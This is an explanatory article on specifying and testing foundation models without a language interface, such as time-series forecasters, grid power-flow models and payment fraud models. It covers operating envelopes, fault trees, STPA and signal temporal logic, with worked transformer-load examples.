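# Specifying and Testing the Behaviour of Foundation Models That Have No Language Interface

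## What these models are, where they are used and why they cannot be asked

A foundation model is a neural network that a developer trains once on a broad body of data and that many people then apply to their own tasks. The best-known ones work in language, but others take in and produce only numbers, which may represent the load on an electricity network, the vibration of a bearing, a record of card payments, the orders on an exchange or the commands to a motor. A utility or factory that runs such a model cannot tell it in words what to avoid, or ask it beforehand what it will do. The operator has to use other means, such as setting requirements on the numbers, giving the model an input or objective it accepts, testing it from outside, or using separate equipment to limit what the output can do.

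Forecasting models are the most mature of these. Developers pretrain a *time-series foundation model* on many series from many fields so that users can apply it to a new series, often without further training. *Zero-shot* use means running the model on a series, plant or task it was not trained on. The *context* is the past values that the user supplies, and a *covariate* is a second series that helps the forecast, such as temperature for electricity load.

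### How a context becomes a forecast

Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM-3 and Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 are the current versions of three prominent families. All three are transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in which attention layers let each position in a sequence draw on other positions. They are small compared with language models. Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters and TimesFM-3 has 330 million.

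The models first rescale each series, because a series in megawatts and one in degrees may differ by orders of magnitude. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) normalises each input with statistics from its own history, and the other two models do something similar. The network then works on the shape of the rescaled series, so nothing in its input marks a physical limit, such as the 8 bar at which a relief valve opens.

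The software then cuts the series into patches, short runs of consecutive values that serve as words do in a language model. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) uses patches of 32 time steps, so one patch of hourly data covers a day and a third. A small network turns each patch into a vector. Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 also take a row of flags marking which readings are missing, so that they can distinguish a gap from a true zero.

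These models combine information mainly through attention. Chronos-2 alternates between layers that combine information along time within a series and layers that combine it across related series at the same moment. TimesFM-3 alternates in the same way. For covariates with a known future, such as a holiday calendar or a weather forecast, it also joins the coming patches to the present one. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) has no cross-series step and treats every variable as a separate series, so a temperature record cannot be used to forecast load.

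Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 predict a whole stretch of future patches in one pass. Moirai 2.0 can predict several patches at a time, but for longer forecasts it feeds its own predictions back in as input. To carry uncertainty from one step to the next, it expands nine candidate values into 81 at each step and then reduces them to nine again. Liu and colleagues report that Moirai 2.0's accuracy declines at longer horizons.

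What comes out at each future step is a set of quantile forecasts. A *quantile forecast* is a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability: if the 0.9 quantile for 6 p.m. is 500 megawatts, the load should come in under 500 nine times in ten. If it really does so about nine times in ten, the forecasts have good *calibration*, meaning that stated probabilities agree with how often the events happen. The training objective that produces quantiles is short enough to write out. For quantile level q, forecast f and actual outcome y:

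- loss = q × (y − f), when y is at or above f
- loss = (1 − q) × (f − y), when y is below f

With q at 0.9, a forecast 10 megawatts too low gives a loss of 9 and a forecast 10 megawatts too high gives a loss of 1, which favours higher forecasts. Raising f slightly adds (1 − q) per unit to the loss when the outcome lies below f and subtracts q per unit when it lies above, so the average loss is smallest where the probability of an outcome below f equals q. Liu and colleagues average this loss over nine levels with equal weight, and mention that a developer could weight some levels more heavily. The loss does not account for what an error would mean for a particular operator, so an underestimate that overloads a power line counts the same as an underestimate of ice cream sales if the two are the same size after rescaling.

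TimesFM-3 and Moirai 2.0 forecast the nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9, so neither directly provides the quantile an operator needs to plan for the worst hour in a hundred. Chronos-2's quantiles extend to 0.01 and 0.99. In all three models, each quantile describes a single time step. If each hour of a day has a 10% chance of exceeding its 0.9 quantile, the chance that at least one hour does can be anywhere from 10% to nearly 100%, depending on how the hourly values are related.

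The models' breadth comes from pretraining. Jain and Sen used more than a trillion real and synthetic time points, and Liu and colleagues used 36 million series with about 295 billion observations. Few public datasets contain many related series recorded together, so Ansari and colleagues generated simple artificial ones. They coupled these at random, either at the same instant or with a delay, so that the network had to infer each coupling from the context. Chronos-2 applies that general skill to whatever context the operator supplies at a new plant.

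The team's test on river flow shows most clearly how far zero-shot use goes. The task was to predict discharge in 1,582 German catchments from weather data, scored so that 1.0 is a perfect match. With no training on river discharge, Chronos-2 reached an impressive median of 0.68 with the weather covariates, but only 0.15 without them. A group of networks trained specifically on these catchments reached 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched that after some further training on the same data. An operator who skips the further training may therefore give up a good deal of accuracy, and a zero-shot model can depend heavily on one covariate feed.

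### Which kinds exist, and which are in service

Forecasting models have reached ordinary commercial software. Google Cloud's *The TimesFM model* describes a version that handles one series at a time. It is built into BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, and is available in every region where BigQuery runs. But *Google releases TimesFM-3* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that Google limited the public weights of TimesFM-3 at launch to non-commercial, non-production use, so a plant could experiment with them but not use them in its operations.

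Salesforce uses its Moirai models internally. *Fine-Tuning Time-Series Foundation Models on Business Data* describes how its engineers trained earlier Moirai versions further on 1.3 billion time steps of the company's own cloud records, which cut the larger model's scaled error from 0.853 to 0.731. They then put the result into the internal forecasting platform, and call the work "still early". Salesforce also promotes Moirai for staffing contact centres. *Mastering Time Series Forecasting with Morai* cites customer feedback of a 14% improvement on understaffing and nearly 40% on overstaffing, but does not explain how this was measured. Amazon has released Chronos-2 openly, and the model's published case studies, on disease, prices, ecosystems and rivers, are tests on recorded data.

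Power-flow models calculate the voltages in a grid and the flow on each line from the grid's layout and loads. In the "optimal" version of the problem, they also find the cheapest generator settings that stay within the grid's limits. Exact alternating-current (AC) solvers are slow, and the usual shortcut, the direct-current (DC) approximation, leaves out voltage magnitudes and reactive power. Grid operators need many of these calculations because a large operator checks around 10,000 possible failures every few minutes.

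Three unrelated projects in this area share the name GridFM. IBM Research founded the first, an open community that now has more than 200 member organisations and whose solver is called GENCO. Microsoft Research runs the second, whose model is called GridSFM. The third comes from Yanbu Industrial College in Saudi Arabia. *GridFM* (2026) adapts a pretrained time-series model to forecast load, prices, emissions and renewable output from New York data, and does not compute power flow.

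GENCO predicts a state of the grid, measures how badly the prediction violates the balance of power at each bus (a node of the grid), and feeds that error into the next round of prediction (*GENCO*, 2026). For generator settings, a final function restricts each output to its permitted range. IBM Research's *From vision to reality* reports that GENCO computes power flow up to 30 times as fast as a standard AC solver, and that it was validated on a full year of operating data from the 1,200-bus transmission network of Hydro-Québec, the Canadian utility. The paper recommends running GENCO on the bulk of cases, using the power-balance errors to flag suspicious ones, and sending those to a classical solver. It does not offer GENCO as a replacement for real-time tools.

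Hydro-Québec's work with GENCO validates a foundation model on recorded data. The neural networks it is documented as using to forecast load are a separate deployment, and they are purpose-built forecasters, not foundation models.

Microsoft's model does a narrower job and depends more on local training. *GridSFM* (2026) describes a 15-million-parameter network, pretrained on more than 50 grid layouts, that maps a grid and its loads to generator outputs and voltages. The user then trains it further for a specific grid. The code and weights have been open since May 2026, according to Microsoft Research's *GridFM* project page.

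Independent testing suggests that calling these "foundation" models is still somewhat generous. *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow* (Jolotia and Pareek, 2026) tested GENCO, GridSFM and a third model, LUMINA, on altered grids, unfamiliar loads and unseen grids, and compared them with the DC approximation. All three did worse outside the load range they were trained on. GridSFM failed on the unseen grid that was least like its training data. Adding a line reduced accuracy more than removing one, and when the added lines were long enough, LUMINA and a fine-tuned GENCO were less accurate than the DC approximation. IBM Research reports that GENCO beat DC solvers with up to 20 components out of service. The two findings are compatible because IBM's result concerns equipment failures, so an operator relying on those tests alone would have learned nothing about new lines.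 Power-flow models are still at the research stage, and GENCO is the closest to a pilot.

The clearest example of a foundation model making a difference in live operation is in payments. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, announced its Payments Foundation Model in 2025 after training it on tens of billions of transactions. Its first reported use was against card testing, in which fraudsters try out stolen card numbers to find the ones that work. Stripe advertised a 64% increase in its detection rate for such attacks on large businesses. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with the company's head of data and AI, reports that the rate rose from 59% to 97%, so the 64% is a relative increase. Stripe's announcement doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which is also needed to judge how well the model detects attacks.

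Stripe said at the launch that the model "will be deployed" across its payment products, and the trade outlet The Stack reported that the integration was under way. The model uses a design borrowed from language models, but its inputs are not text. Gautam Kedia, who leads applied machine learning at Stripe, told The Stack that payments, like language, have an order and a structure, but they have fewer distinct tokens and sparser context.

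*Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (Flinter, 2026) describes a "large tabular model" that Mastercard is training on billions of anonymised transactions. In experiments, it was better than current models at recognising rare but honest purchases that tend to set off fraud alarms, such as a wedding ring. Mastercard plans to use the model in products but has not yet done so. Revolut, a digital bank, has built a comparable model, PRAGMA, on records of its customers' banking activity and has published test results.

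The market models described in the open literature are research models. Kronos is pretrained on candlestick data (the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices in each time interval), and TradeFM generates streams of trades that its developers run in a simulator. Trading firms seldom publish what they use, so the lack of a documented deployment is weak evidence that none exists.

Industrial sensor models read vibration, temperature, current and similar signals. Small single-task models are already common, and some modern factory controllers run them on the device. Broad pretrained models are newer. The best-known commercial example, Newton from the start-up Archetype AI, is a tool for monitoring and interpretation, and early customer projects are closer to pilots than to routine use.

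Learned controllers output commands to motors or valves. Developers pretrain the general-purpose kind, called *behavioural foundation models*, without a task and specify one later as a reward function, a goal state or a demonstration. These models are at the research stage, mostly controlling simulated bodies and laboratory robots.

### Instructions, refusals, reasons and questions

Much of the assurance around language models depends on language. Operators write instructions and check whether the model follows them. Developers train it to refuse certain requests, and testers count the refusals. People read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. They also ask it questions, rephrase them, and follow up on odd replies. None of this is fully reliable, because models sometimes ignore instructions, and the reasons a model writes down need not be the ones that produced its answer. Still,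 each method gives an operator an easy first look at how the system will treat a case nobody has tried.

A purely numerical model has no input equivalent to a written instruction. Chronos-2 accepts past values, covariates, missing-value flags and labels showing which series belong together, but not rules. An operator can add a covariate for "valve closed", but the network will use it as evidence about the series, not as a prohibition.

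These models also lack a reliable way to refuse an input. A forecasting model returns quantiles for any context, including a nonsensical one. Classical power-flow solvers have a crude form of refusal, because the calculation may fail to converge on a difficult case, which alerts the engineer. IBM Research lists as an advantage of GENCO that it always returns a result when estimating a grid's state from measurements, even where classical methods fail. This helps throughput but removes a warning, which is one reason the recommended power-balance check matters so much. GridSFM comes closer to refusing because it predicts whether the problem has a feasible solution, but that prediction comes from the same network as its other outputs.

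The nearest substitute for stated reasons is attribution, a calculation of how much each input contributed to an output. The Yanbu *GridFM* includes this calculation. An attribution score can show that temperature drove yesterday's forecast, which is useful in an investigation, but it doesn't give a rule for what the model will do tomorrow. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, recommends that operators request outputs with clear documentation of how the system reached its decisions. A model that outputs only nine numbers per time step cannot supply this documentation. These models are better suited to another of the guidance's recommendations, that staff be trained to check outputs against other evidence, such as a second sensor, a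 voltage reading or their own senses.

An operator can still put a what-if question to such a model as numbers. Ansari and colleagues gave Chronos-2 made-up future promotion schedules for a shop and compared the resulting sales forecasts. With no promotions the forecast settled at its lower level, and with heavy promotion it moved to the upper one. With promotions every day, which had never happened in the shop's history, the model predicted high sales with a much wider range of uncertainty. They conclude that the model has "internalized" the link between customer numbers and sales. A few plotted retail examples are too little evidence for that, but they do show that a what-if question can get an interpretable answer, and that in this case an unfamiliar input widened the forecast's uncertainty range, as one would hope. An operator would have to test whether the same happens with another plant's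 data.

An operator can't get a quick first impression of a numerical model by talking to it, but can test it quickly. Chronos-2 forecasts 100 series in under a second on a mid-range graphics processor, so an operator can run a very large number of trials where a conversation would allow a few. The answers are also easier to check. A forecast of tomorrow's load can be compared with the actual load the next day, and anyone can put a power-flow solution back into the equations and measure the error. These checks only work if somebody has specified what to measure.

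Newton is a boundary case, because it puts a language interface on top of sensor data. A user can type a question about a machine and read an answer in prose, but an instruction typed in the same box does not necessarily govern the whole system. In a system of this kind, one part turns the signals into internal numerical representations and another part turns those into text. An instruction such as "treat any pressure above 8 bar as an emergency" may change what the text part reports without changing how the numerical part processes the signal. It may then have no effect on another program that takes its numbers directly from the numerical part. Because the text part generates the answers, even a fluent account of a vibration signal may be wrong about what the numerical part computed. For assurance, then, such a system counts as a language model where a person reads its text and as a numerical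 model wherever its numbers are used directly.

### Informing a person and moving equipment

Being unable to question a model matters more in some places than in others. *Operational technology* is the computers and networks that run physical processes, such as power stations and factory lines, and the models used closest to the machinery tend to be ones that nobody can question. Industry uses the Purdue model to sort this equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process, from sensors and valves at Level 0 to office networks at Levels 4 and 5. CISA places predictive models mostly at Levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at Levels 4 and 5.

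Suppose a model's forecast of the pressure in a tank is 5% too low. The last column of the table describes this error at each level.

| Purdue level | Uses of AI that CISA lists | What the low forecast leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5: business networks | Improving workflows; analysing exported plant data | A planner budgets too little for maintenance and corrects it next quarter |
| 3: supervision of a site | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators | An engineer postpones an inspection; there are days in which real readings can contradict the forecast |
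| 2: supervision of one process | Spotting early signs of equipment faults and alerting operators | The alert comes late; the operator has minutes, and can still see the actual gauge |
| 1: local controllers | Local anomaly detection, load balancing, keeping a known safe state | The controller feeds a tank that is fuller than forecast; only a relief valve or an independent trip remains |
| 0: sensors and actuators | Source of data for models | No forecast happens here, but a sensor that reads low can cause the same error at every level above |

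Further down the table, there is less time to correct errors and there are fewer independent checks. A wrong forecast in an office is a wrong number in a document, but Level 1 introduces feedback, because a controller's output changes the process and the resulting readings become the model's next context. One error can therefore lead to more, and the model may soon be working in conditions that no test on recorded data contained, because its own outputs produced them.

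CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. The advice is sensible, but no person can approve each command when a system sends many every second. Even when there is time for approval, it can become a habit, and if an operator always accepts a model's forecast, the model in effect controls the equipment. In the same guidance, CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may miss problems that it misses and lose the skill to run the plant manually.

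The level therefore depends on the installation, not the model. GridSFM outputs generator settings. These are advice if an engineer uses them as a starting point for a conventional solver, but the same settings would be commands if software sent them straight to the generators. Evidence an operator gathered for the first arrangement would not carry over to the second.

Payment networks have no Purdue levels, but the same division applies to them. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* describes how the predictions of the company's fraud models automatically trigger a block, a puzzle to filter out bots or an extra identity check, whichever has the highest expected profit, without a person reading the score first. Merchants can influence the outcome by setting how much risk they accept, which is about as close as they come to instructing the system. Stripe says it wrongly blocks fewer than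 0.05% of legitimate payments. A customer whose payment fails can usually try again, and a merchant can refund a bad charge. A plant operator cannot undo a burst tank, and so has much less room to learn the error rate from experience.

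## Writing acceptable behaviour as requirements on signals

An operator has to decide what counts as acceptable before testing a model, because testing means comparing its output with a standard. For a numerical model, the operator lists the harms to prevent, works out which outputs could contribute to them, states the conditions in which the model will run, and then writes each requirement precisely enough for a computer to check it against recorded numbers.

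The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 15 of them (44%), compared with 20% for changes after commissioning and 15% for design and implementation, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the 1995 analysis and describes its findings as still valid. The sample is small and long predates foundation models, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

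*What Went Wrong?*, a book on industrial accidents, describes a typical case in Chapter 33, "Control". A site relied on its ordinary water supply for firefighting and had a low-pressure alarm so that staff could bring in another supply if the pressure fell. Somebody shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the line stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound. The instrument measured pressure correctly, but its designers had specified pressure when they wanted to know whether water was available.

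### From harms to model outputs

HSE's *Control systems* defines a safety function as the ability to prevent a hazard from starting, or to detect its onset and then end it, reach a safe state or limit the consequences. Everything needed to perform that function counts as safety-related, including utilities. So if a site's overload protection needs a load forecast to work, the forecasting model and the weather feed it depends on are both safety-related.

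Fault trees are a common way to trace a harm back to such components. The analyst puts one harmful event at the top and writes beneath it the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins them if any one is enough, and an AND gate if they must all happen. The branches end in basic events, such as a failed sensor. A transformer overload, for example, might require high demand AND a failed limiter AND either a forecast that was too low OR a warning that staff overlooked. The tree shows the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the harm, called minimal cut sets. Here there are two, each with three events. A cut set with only one event would mean that component has no backup.

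Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, add deliberate attacks and defences to the tree and apply it to Gridshield, a system that prevents electricity grid disruptions by adjusting the charging power of electric vehicles. A sender monitors critical equipment and broadcasts commands to receivers in the chargers, which change the power. Gridshield backs up an ordinary load-management system, which can fail through a cyberattack, a sensor error or a cloud outage. The team consulted experts to draw up the tree, which covers failures of both systems, including the case where more receivers fail together than the system can tolerate.

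An analyst can use formal queries to ask whether switching on Gridshield is always enough to prevent a physical overload, or which smallest combinations of events in the tree lead to the undesired state when someone tampers with a sensor while Gridshield and a sanity check are both off. Soltani and colleagues show how to write such queries but leave the tools for answering them to future work. They also conclude that large-scale attacks are unlikely without an insider. That conclusion is a little strong, because the tree has no probabilities and can show only that the attack paths it includes need an insider.

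A forecasting model would go beside the sensor error in the Gridshield fault tree, because a low forecast leads to the same wrong balancing decision. A basic event in a fault tree either happens or does not, but a forecast is nearly always wrong by some amount. The analyst therefore has to decide how low a forecast must be, and for how long, to count as the event "forecast too low", and that decision is already a requirement on a signal.

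Fault trees are also weak on harms that occur while every component works as designed, which is a serious gap for a learned model. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson, examines control actions instead of failures. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, draws the loops through which people and machines control the process, and examines each command in those loops. A command can be unsafe because it is not given when needed, is given when harmful, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or lasts too long. The analyst then looks for the circumstances that would lead to each case.

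A system that acts on forecasts can issue or withdraw the command "reduce charging power" at the wrong time. A low forecast can delay the command until the transformer is already hot. If the forecast drops briefly, the system may withdraw the command too soon. A high forecast can trigger it on a quiet night and leave ambulances uncharged. In all of these cases, the model may be performing as well as it did in testing. STPA is therefore probably a better starting point for a foundation model than a fault tree, which can be drawn afterwards to check which backups would also have to fail.

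### Stating the operating envelope

The *operating envelope* is the range of conditions and outputs within which the operator accepts the model's use. For a load forecaster, it might specify hourly data, at least three weeks of context, at most 5% of readings missing, outdoor temperatures between −15 and 35 °C, and forecasts up to 48 hours ahead. For a power-flow model, the envelope also needs to list the permitted grid layouts, because long new lines can make such a model less accurate than the DC approximation.

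Setting a separate range for each variable makes checking easy but allows combinations that nobody has tested. A site may have had days at 35 °C and days with a public holiday's load, but never both on the same day. The operator can add limits on combinations, but this makes the list longer and puts the model out of bounds more often. Some conditions, such as a large factory having just connected to the feeder, do not appear in the data at all, so a person has to record them before any software can act on them.

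Most requirements then take the form "if the inputs are inside the envelope, the output is acceptable". In logic, such a statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a model whose inputs were outside the envelope all year would meet the requirement whatever it output. The operator therefore needs a separate requirement for behaviour outside the envelope, and should report how much of the time the inputs were inside it.

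### Signal temporal logic

A computer can only check a requirement that has one meaning. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for requirements on signals over time, such as "pressure never stays above 8 bar for more than 10 seconds". The older linear temporal logic (LTL) describes events that are true or false at each step. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) notes that researchers in control and robotics prefer STL because it includes numerical constants and so can describe real-valued behaviour.

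An STL requirement is built from comparisons such as "load ≤ 10", the connectives *not*, *and* and *or*, and three time operators. Each time operator has a window, [a, b], measured from the moment of evaluation. Besides a verdict of true or false, STL gives a *satisfaction margin*, known in the literature as "robustness", which is a signed number that measures by how much a signal meets or breaks the requirement. The table follows the definitions in *GradSTL*, by Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, with the comparison reversed to suit an upper limit.

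| Requirement | When it holds | Satisfaction margin |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ c | The value is at or below the limit c | c − x |
| not A | A does not hold | The margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | Both hold | The smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | At least one holds | The larger of the two margins |
| always[a, b] A | A holds at every sample in the window | The smallest margin of A in the window |
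| eventually[a, b] A | A holds at one or more samples in the window | The largest margin of A in the window |
| A until[a, b] B | B holds at some sample in the window, and A holds up to then | At each possible moment for B, take the smaller of B's margin there and A's lowest margin up to then; keep the largest result |

The signal meets the requirement if the margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. Chevallier and colleagues point out that a margin of exactly zero does not determine whether the requirement is met. The 8-bar requirement becomes `always eventually[0, 10 s] (pressure ≤ 8)`, which means that at every moment, the pressure must be at or below 8 bar at some point within the next 10 seconds.

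Definitions still differ slightly between papers, and an operator is most likely to notice this with *until*. Take the requirement "the pump stays off until the valve has closed, between 30 and 60 seconds from now". Under the definition in *GradSTL*, the pump has to be off only from second 30 onwards. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Serizawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) requires it to be off from the start. If the pump runs for the first 20 seconds, one checker passes the record and the other fails it. An operator should therefore test a new STL tool on a few short signals with known answers. Chevallier and colleagues used a theorem prover to prove that the sign of their margin agrees with the true-or-false meaning, then generated the program automatically from the proven definitions. Their software also accepts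 readings at irregular intervals, which earlier tools for training networks with STL did not.

### A transformer above its rating

Suppose a transformer has a rating of 10 megavolt-amperes (MVA), and its load, sampled every 5 minutes, is 9.8, 10.3, 10.1 and 9.7 MVA. The operator considers two requirements. The first, that the load never exceeds 10 MVA, is written always[0, 15] (load ≤ 10). The second, that any excess ends within 15 minutes, is written always[0, 15] eventually[0, 15] (load ≤ 10).

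| Minute | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load (MVA) | 9.8 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| Margin of "load ≤ 10" | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Largest margin within the next 15 minutes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The load fails "Never above 10" with a margin of −0.3, the smallest number in the third row. The same load meets "Any excess ends within 15 minutes" with a margin of 0.3, the smallest number in the last row. Only someone who knows how fast the transformer heats up can choose between the two requirements.

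The last row depends on a convention. At minute 10 the window should run to minute 25, but the record stops at minute 15, so the calculation cuts the window off there. This doesn't affect the result here because the load has already recovered. If the record had ended at minute 10, the time-limit requirement would have failed with a margin of −0.1, although the excess had lasted only 5 minutes and might still have ended in time. Serizawa and colleagues note that a signal has to be long enough for the margin to be meaningful. A two-minute surge between readings would also go undetected under either requirement, because it would not appear in the record.

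The margin of 0.3 is the headroom at the best moment, so it would still be 0.3 if the load had peaked at 14 MVA instead of 10.3. To rule out such a peak, the operator would need a separate ceiling, such as "never above 12". The margin also doesn't measure how quickly the load recovered.

A worse gap appears if the load repeats the pattern 10.3, 10.3, 9.9 all day. Every 15-minute window contains a reading of 9.9, so the time-limit requirement holds with a margin of 0.1 even though two of every three readings are above the rating. To close this gap, the operator could require that whenever the load exceeds 10, it returns to 10 or below within 15 minutes and stays there for an hour: always (load > 10 implies eventually[0, 15] always[0, 60] (load ≤ 10)). In STL, "A implies B" is short for "not A, or B".

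Requirements measured in different units are hard to combine. If the load is 0.3 MVA over its limit and the oil is 2 °C over its own, the margin of the two requirements joined by *and* is −2, and the overload does not affect the result. Dividing each margin by its limit helps, but the operator still has to decide whether being 3% over the load limit is as bad as being 3% over the temperature limit. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) mentions this as a known difficulty in falsification, the automated search in simulation for a case with a negative margin.

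### Requirements for a controller and for a forecaster

A controller's output changes the process, so the operator can put requirements on the process itself. For example, Serizawa and colleagues require a simulated vehicle to complete a driving task and never enter an obstacle. If the vehicle enters an obstacle it could have avoided, the controller is at fault.

The process is partly random, so the operator must also choose which statistic to judge the controller by. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, warn against the average margin, because a few runs with large margins can keep it positive while most runs break the requirement. If one run in ten has a margin of 5 and the other nine have −0.1, the average is 0.41, but 90% of runs fail. Bozkurt and colleagues aim to maximise the probability of meeting the requirement, and use the average margin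 only as an additional measure.

"Load never above 10" is a requirement on the grid rather than the forecaster, because a forecast does not change tomorrow's load unless somebody acts on it. A forecaster that correctly predicts a load of 10.3 is working as it should. The operator also cannot require the forecast to be right, since some of what determines the load has not happened yet. The operator can reasonably require four other things.

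- **Calibration.** No single forecast can meet or break this requirement, so the operator has to set a period and a tolerance. The software can then compute the running fraction of outcomes below the 0.9 quantile as a signal of its own, and an STL limit can apply to that: always (0.87 ≤ fraction ≤ 0.93). How to measure calibration properly is a matter for the evaluation stage.
- **Physical possibility.** A forecast of solar output should never be negative, and should be zero at night. A load forecast should not exceed what the connected equipment can draw. The 0.9 quantile should never be below the 0.5 quantile. A computer can check these requirements before the outcome is known, and even one violation is a defect.
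- **Consistency across related series.** The loads on the feeders of a substation add up to the substation's load, apart from losses, and forecasts of the average load should add up as well. Quantiles generally do not. If two feeders have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 MVA, their 0.9 quantiles are each 1.28 above average and sum to 2.56, but the correct 0.9 quantile for the total is only 1.81 above average. A rule that quantiles must add up would reject the correct forecast. For models that produce only quantiles, such as Chronos-2, the operator can compare the medians and allow some tolerance.
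- **Silence outside the envelope.** These models return numbers for any input, so the requirement has to apply to the model together with the software around it, which must withhold the forecast or mark it as unusable.

STL can also be applied to the forecast, for instance to raise an alert when the predicted load violates the requirement "never above 10". However, each quantile describes only one time step. If the 0.9 quantile stays below 10 at each of four steps, the chance that the load stays below 10 throughout could still be as low as 60%. Statistical methods that calibrate the margin of the whole requirement, rather than the value at each step, can give a better bound.

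### Learning requirements from records and from experts

Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe writing specifications by hand as error-prone and a bottleneck for formal methods. Their survey covers programs that learn an LTL formula from recorded examples of good and bad behaviour. The programs look for the smallest formula that accepts every good example and rejects every bad one. Without the size requirement, a program could list the differences between the examples and learn no general rule.

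Operators usually have many good examples and few bad ones, and deliberately producing more bad ones can be dangerous. With good examples alone, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which accepts everything. One remedy is to look for the strictest formula below a certain size. If an electrical transformer's load never exceeded 8.9 MVA last year, the equivalent search in STL would favour "never above 8.9 MVA", and the data would not show whether that number came from a safety rule or a mild winter.

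When signals are labelled good or bad, a rule can be learned from the labels, and it helps to know how far to trust that rule. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that represents an STL formula, including its structure and constants, so that good signals get positive margins and bad ones get negative margins. It then applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single label. The set contains the true label with at least a chosen probability.

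The method tests the formula on labelled examples that it set aside during training. An example scores 0 if its margin is clearly on the correct side of zero, 1 if the margin is close to zero, and some larger number if it is clearly on the wrong side. For a new signal, the program tries each label in turn and calculates

p = (number of set-aside examples that score at least as high + 1) / (number of set-aside examples + 1)

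The program keeps every label whose p is above the permitted error rate. Suppose there are 99 set-aside examples, of which 85 score 0, 10 score 1 and 4 are clearly wrong, and the permitted error rate is 10%. A new signal with a clearly positive margin gets p = 1 for "good" and (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05 for "bad", so the program keeps only "good". A signal with a margin close to zero scores 1 under either label, which gives p = (14 + 1)/100 = 0.15 for both. The program then keeps both labels, which leaves the case undecided, and it is sensible to ask a person.

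Li and colleagues build a smooth version of this calculation into training. On benchmark data, their formulas misclassified fewer signals and produced smaller label sets than earlier methods did. The guarantee holds only while new signals come from the same distribution as the set-aside ones. It also covers only agreement with the labels, so if the staff who labelled the signals shared a misconception, the formula will reproduce it.

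Records from a real plant also contain errors. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for sensor errors and lost data by treating each recorded sequence as one of several that might have occurred. For a sequence of two steps and two possible events, allowing for one error gives five candidates. The learned formula has to fit at least one candidate for each recorded sequence, not necessarily the recorded one. On corrupted records, this method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than existing methods did. However, the user has to know in advance how many errors a record may contain, which is difficult when a sensor fails intermittently.

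Another approach is to have an expert label well-chosen cases, which doesn't require the expert to read any formulas. Suppose that "never above 11" and "any excess ends within 15 minutes" both fit everything an engineer has labelled so far. A load of 10.5 for half an hour meets the first requirement but breaks the second, so the engineer's verdict on that signal eliminates one of them. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate this for LTL. Their program lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels so far, finds a sequence of events that satisfies one of them but not another, asks for a label and discards every formula that the answer contradicts.

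Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas, 20 with arbitrary sequences of events and 16 in simulated environments such as a taxi service. When it compared all remaining candidates before stopping, it found a formula equivalent to the target in every run. There were up to 5.1 million candidates, but the program needed an average of only 16.2 labels for arbitrary sequences and 12.5 in the environments, including the ten for the initial examples.

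Stopping early was much less reliable. When the program compared only the three most promising rivals, it succeeded in 40 to 64 of 80 runs in the environments, depending on how it ranked the rivals. Random testing afterwards rarely exposed the wrong formulas. Of 135 wrong formulas, 60 random test runs caught 3, and 300 caught 21. The formulas that testing missed misclassified at most 0.2% of random runs. A safety requirement may exist precisely for those 0.2%, so a learned rule that agrees with nearly all of the record can still be wrong.

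The expert can also give hints in ordinary language, such as "a delivery must follow every pickup". Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. But when the program used wrong hints to narrow the search, the number of successful runs in the environments fell from 80 out of 80 to 43. Wrong hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which candidates to compare first. An operator should probably treat an engineer's explanations the same way, as suggestions about where to look first.

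The expert in these experiments was a program that always answered correctly, and Roy and Huang leave human users and mistaken labels to future work. Their method works on true-or-false events, so to apply it to the transformer, somebody would first have to define an event such as "load above 10", which settles the threshold before learning begins. Linard and Tůmová's 2020 method learns STL formulas from queries, but it needs a teacher who can also judge whole formulas.

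### Knowing what to require

The main objection to using STL is that making a requirement precise is easier than choosing the right one. The water-supply alarm's requirement was already precise, so writing it in STL would have changed nothing. HSE's figures support this objection as much as they support formal methods, because "inadequate specification" includes requirements that were precise but wrong.

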